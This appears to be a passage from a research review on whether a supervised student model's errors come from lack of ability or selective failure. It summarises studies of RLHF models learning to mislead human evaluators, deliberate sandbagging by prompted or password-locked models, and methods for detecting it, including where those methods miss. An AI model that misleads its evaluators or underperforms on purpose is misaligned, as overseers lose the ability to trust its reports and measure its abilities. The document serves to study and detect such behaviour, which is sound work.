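Models trained under different supervision can have similar overall scores but fail on different inputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) changed only the reward and tested the resulting models on the same 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy was 76.8% after training with the paper's judge, 76.9% with the answer key, and 72.8% with random rewards. The first two models may still have failed on different problems. In the study by Yue and Vance, students of strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 questions and students trained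 with random rejections refused 26.6, but the two groups tended to refuse different kinds of question.

### The same questions before and after training

Researchers with only one supervisor can compare a model with its own earlier version on the same questions. This also holds question difficulty constant, but anything that changed during training could explain a difference. Some right answers turn wrong even without an outside supervisor. When Yue and Vance rewarded students for giving the same answer as most of their own earlier attempts, about 1 in 100 answers to new questions changed from right to wrong.

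*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known study of this type that looked at the supervisors' mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each task, the models answered the same 250 questions before and after training, and people judged the outputs. The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a passage and ten to check a program.

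| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved more of their wrong outputs. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Without this restriction, training might have raised the figure just by fixing errors on questions where mistakes are easy to spot.

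Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. They spent about as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on the later outputs, so a few easily misled people could not have caused the result.

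In programming, approval and evaluation error rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points). Since accuracy hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs, so the evaluators had not simply become more lenient. Other models, trained with a reward for actual correctness, became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the rise in evaluation error.

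The study found that people became worse at judging the models' errors, not that the models made more errors where people were weak judges. When a supervisor judges answers, its blind spot depends on the answers as well as the questions, so training can enlarge the blind spot without adding errors. A researcher who defined the blind spot after training could mistake this for a student failing more often where supervision is weak. Defining it from the supervisor's judgements of answers the model gave before training would avoid this mistake.

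*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) later made a similar comparison with an automated evaluator, which it kept fixed while training a model to propose improvements to other models' training. After 16 steps, 18% of the proposals that the evaluator rewarded were worse than the average of their group. This rose to 46% after 64 steps and 55% after 128. Because the evaluator was fixed, the rise must come from changes in the proposals, but later proposals may also have been harder for any evaluator to rank. With the paper's own method, which does not rely on a fixed evaluator, the rate stayed between 30% and 36%.

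*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) kept the material fixed while the judge changed. The judge shared its weights with the model in training, so training altered both. On 6,433 pairs of existing arguments, the trained judge agreed with human preferences about 82% of the time, as often as before training. This rules out a general decline in its judgement on those pairs, but the trained model's own new arguments could still mislead it.

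An evaluator that has the correct answer may be much harder to mislead. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), automated judges graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The researchers checked 100 outputs from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. No judge accepted an answer that people considered wrong, and most judges agreed with people more often on the later outputs. The samples were small and the answers were easier to check than long arguments or programs, so the result may not extend to the tasks that Wen and colleagues studied.

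## Whether the errors look like failures of ability

Matching inputs and changing the supervision both test where a student's errors fall, but errors caused by a lack of ability may also look different from other errors. A model that lacks the ability to answer should make gradually more errors as difficulty rises, vary its answers between attempts, have low confidence, and improve little after a small amount of correct training. A student that could answer correctly but doesn't might instead fail on easy inputs, repeat one wrong answer confidently, and improve quickly with the same training. Experiments have found important exceptions to all of these expectations.

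### How much errors vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They put each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

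Suppose a model gets a four-option question right in 40% of attempts. Under the squared-error version of the measure, the share is 40% if the model always picks the same wrong option and 60% if its wrong answers are spread evenly over all three wrong options. A two-option question has only one wrong option, so the share always equals the model's success rate on that question.

Many weak-to-strong tests have two options, where the split shows only whether the student fails on the same questions each time. A student with a 30% error rate would have a share of 70% if it failed in 30% of attempts at every question, and 0% if it always failed on the same 30% of questions. Lack of ability could produce either pattern, since a student that has learned a fact wrongly will miss the same question every time.

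Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and added Gemma 3 and Llama 3 to study the effect of size. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software bugs to fix (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how a model feels about being disconnected.

Variance made up a larger share of error on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions, although for multiple-choice safety questions the paper shows only the question sets with a noticeable trend. Models also scored lower on questions they reasoned about for longer. This fits the usual expectation that answers vary more when a question is too hard.

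To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share but nearly the same accuracy. The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of a question's options than a short one. If so, the difference could still come from the question, even though the comparison holds the question fixed. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning does not always make errors less consistent.

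As Qwen3 models grew larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on the easiest MMLU questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, while variance fell more slowly on hard ones. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function, increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance.

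Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail on complex tasks in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the results on size are mixed and that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias towards a wrong goal. The smaller models in the imitation experiment had more bias, but only because they were worse at the task. One of the original paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

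The split also assumes that every answer key is correct. If a key is wrong and a model gives the true answer in all 30 attempts, all of its measured error is bias. Faulty keys are likely to be common in the blind spot, so they could explain a low variance share there.

### Shared mistakes without a shared motive

There is good evidence that models can make the same mistake without intending to fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from 12 developers 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared misconceptions and tempting wrong options are much more likely than a hidden motive to make so many developers' models misstate Colombian law in the same way.

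The 87% figure is hard to compare with chance because Manrique and colleagues give no baseline. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would count as 100%, and two models picking at random among three wrong options would average 67%. Some of the agreement also came from problems with the questions. Of the ten hardest, two depended on a document that the models had not seen, one was ambiguous, one rested on contested doctrine and one contained an error.

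The Colombian study used a setting meant to make each model's answers repeatable, so it shows consistency between models rather than across repeated attempts by one model. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine questions about written passages 1,200 times each, without showing it the passages it needed to answer them. On three of the nine, it still chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

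Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and all meant the same thing. On SciQ, a set of science questions also used in weak-to-strong experiments, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A stronger student's remaining errors can therefore look more deliberate simply because fewer of them are inconsistent.

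Low confidence is also a poor guide to these errors. The table shows how well three methods distinguished an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers from its right ones on SciQ. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
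| Asking the model whether its answer was true | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Self-consistent errors can also be peculiar to one model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error. This doesn't contradict the Colombian result, because that result leaves out models that answered correctly. But it means a student's repeated, confident mistake may be a failure of ability even if no other model makes it.

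Repetition and confidence do not show whether a student's errors come from selectivity or difficulty. Varied, uncertain answers fit difficulty better, but an able student could become unsure by training on a supervisor's uncertain labels, and a deliberately failing student could answer at random. Comparing the student with retrained ceiling models is more informative than either sign alone. If the ceiling models repeat the student's wrong answer, the cause is probably the base model or the answer key, but if only the student repeats it, error inherited from the supervisor becomes a leading explanation.

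### Tests for feigned impairment

Psychologists face a similar problem when a patient may be faking a disability, for example to win compensation. They use performance validity tests to check whether a low score reflects real ability. Failing one does not prove faking, because a lack of engagement can also invalidate a score (*Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*).

In a forced-choice test, the patient chooses between two answers, one of them correct. A patient who cannot remember or perceive the right answer should get about half of the items right by guessing. On a 100-item test, guessing would give a score of 35 or lower only about 0.2% of the time, so such a score suggests that the patient recognised the right answers and avoided them. But Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*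 that a substantial proportion of people who fake impairment deliberately randomise their answers, and the test misses them.

Other validity tests use tasks that look hard but most people with a real impairment can do. These tests can detect people who exaggerate without scoring below chance, but they also raise more false alarms. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* set cut-offs that at least 90% of adults with ADHD passed. At those cut-offs, the best measures detected about 60% of people who had been told to fake ADHD.

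*The Bay Area Verbal Learning Test (BAVLT)* reports that its indices flagged 80% of the abnormal scores that were faked and cleared 80% of those that were genuine. If one in ten people with abnormal scores were faking, only about 31% of those flagged would be fakers. The indices also flagged a patient with a severe brain injury, and according to the study, false alarms are likely to be more common among people with greater impairment. A weak student could likewise fail many easy inputs because it lacks the ability to get them right.

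Below-chance scores are even harder to interpret for knowledge questions. A patient who has forgotten which of two pictures they saw has no reason to prefer the wrong one, but a teenager who believes that heavy objects always fall faster will get most true-or-false questions on the subject wrong even when trying their best.

Selecting inputs that the supervisor gets wrong makes such misconceptions more common. On the two-option tasks used by Goel and colleagues, the published averages imply that both students and ceiling models were right on less than half of the inputs that the supervisors got wrong. A clinical cut-off at 50% would therefore flag ordinary students, and even models trained only on correct labels, as suspect, so the ceiling model's score is a better baseline than chance.

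### Applying validity tests to language models

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether below-chance scores could reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). Three small models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. One set of instructions told the models to underperform deliberately, and another told them to pick the option least likely to be correct. The table gives accuracy in economics.

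| Model | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance when told to underperform. The lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, so only Llama's four results tested whether the method could detect underperformance, and it missed all four. It raised no false alarms in the 24 results where the models answered honestly or were only warned that the test was high-stakes.

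The last column shows that Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was specific enough. Llama instead underperformed by choosing option E or F in 58% of its answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotating the options barely changed how often Llama chose E (51% before, 50% after). Llama was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

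Cacioli proposes treating a heavy preference for certain answer positions as a sign of sandbagging. A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), gave two Llama models six kinds of instruction to fail. By its published figures, screening for this preference would catch 7 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, but would miss the vaguest instruction in both models. The screen raised no false alarms in four control conditions that did not ask for failure, such as picking any option, but four is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

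A student might also favour one position because it cannot make sense of the input and falls back on a default letter. Both Llama models chose the letter I every time when the prompt contained only the required answer format and no question. A position preference confined to the blind spot would therefore be worth investigating, but it would not show that the student knew the answers. All three studies used small models that received explicit instructions, so the results may not apply to stronger models or to behaviour learned in training.

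### Error rates that follow difficulty

In the third study, models told to fail still did worse on questions they found hard. The measure of difficulty was crude: a question counted as hard if the same model had missed it in a single honest attempt. Under the vaguest instruction, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38% to 30%. The reported correlation implies that it still answered correctly about 63% of the questions it had got right before, but only about 9% of those it had missed. Under the standard instruction to underperform, the figures were about 41% and 10%.

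An error rate that rises with difficulty is weak evidence against selective failure. A student that deliberately fails on some inputs will still fail on others because they are too hard, so its overall error rate can follow difficulty closely.

Excess failures on easy inputs remain the better evidence against shared difficulty, but they don't show that the student was holding back. It may have learned a wrong rule from the supervisor's labels or had too little training on such inputs.

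### Recovery after a little correct training

If a student already has the ability to answer, a few correct examples might be enough to restore its performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models trained to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Including the password let the researchers measure each model's full ability. They fine-tuned each model repeatedly on a single correct demonstration of a task, then kept the version with the largest gain.

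One model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the training always raised its performance above the level the password unlocked. Another, Oak, underperformed on one set of computer-security problems, where a demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the recovery was much larger than the ability the model had been hiding.

Models that were not underperforming also improved. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it. An ordinary Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models learned to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe because the opponent always responded the same way, which let them copy the winning moves. Keeping the version with the largest gain also makes it easier to find some improvement in any model.

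A recovery test for a weak-to-strong student would need to apply the same brief training to a copy of the ceiling model and measure gains separately inside and outside the blind spot. Suppose the student gains 20 points in the blind spot and about 5 elsewhere, while the ceiling copy gains about 5 in both areas. The student probably already had some ability in the blind spot that it was not using. Its earlier errors there would be hard to attribute to shared difficulty, as long as the training examples did not give away the test answers.

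A slow recovery is harder to interpret, because the student may lack the ability, or the examples may have been too few or too different from the test inputs. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

Inherited error could also explain a quick recovery. Yue and Vance found that changing a grader's verdicts on twelve training answers could make a student refuse most questions of the same kind. If so few wrong verdicts can create a blind spot, a few correct ones might remove it just as easily, whether or not the student had been holding back.
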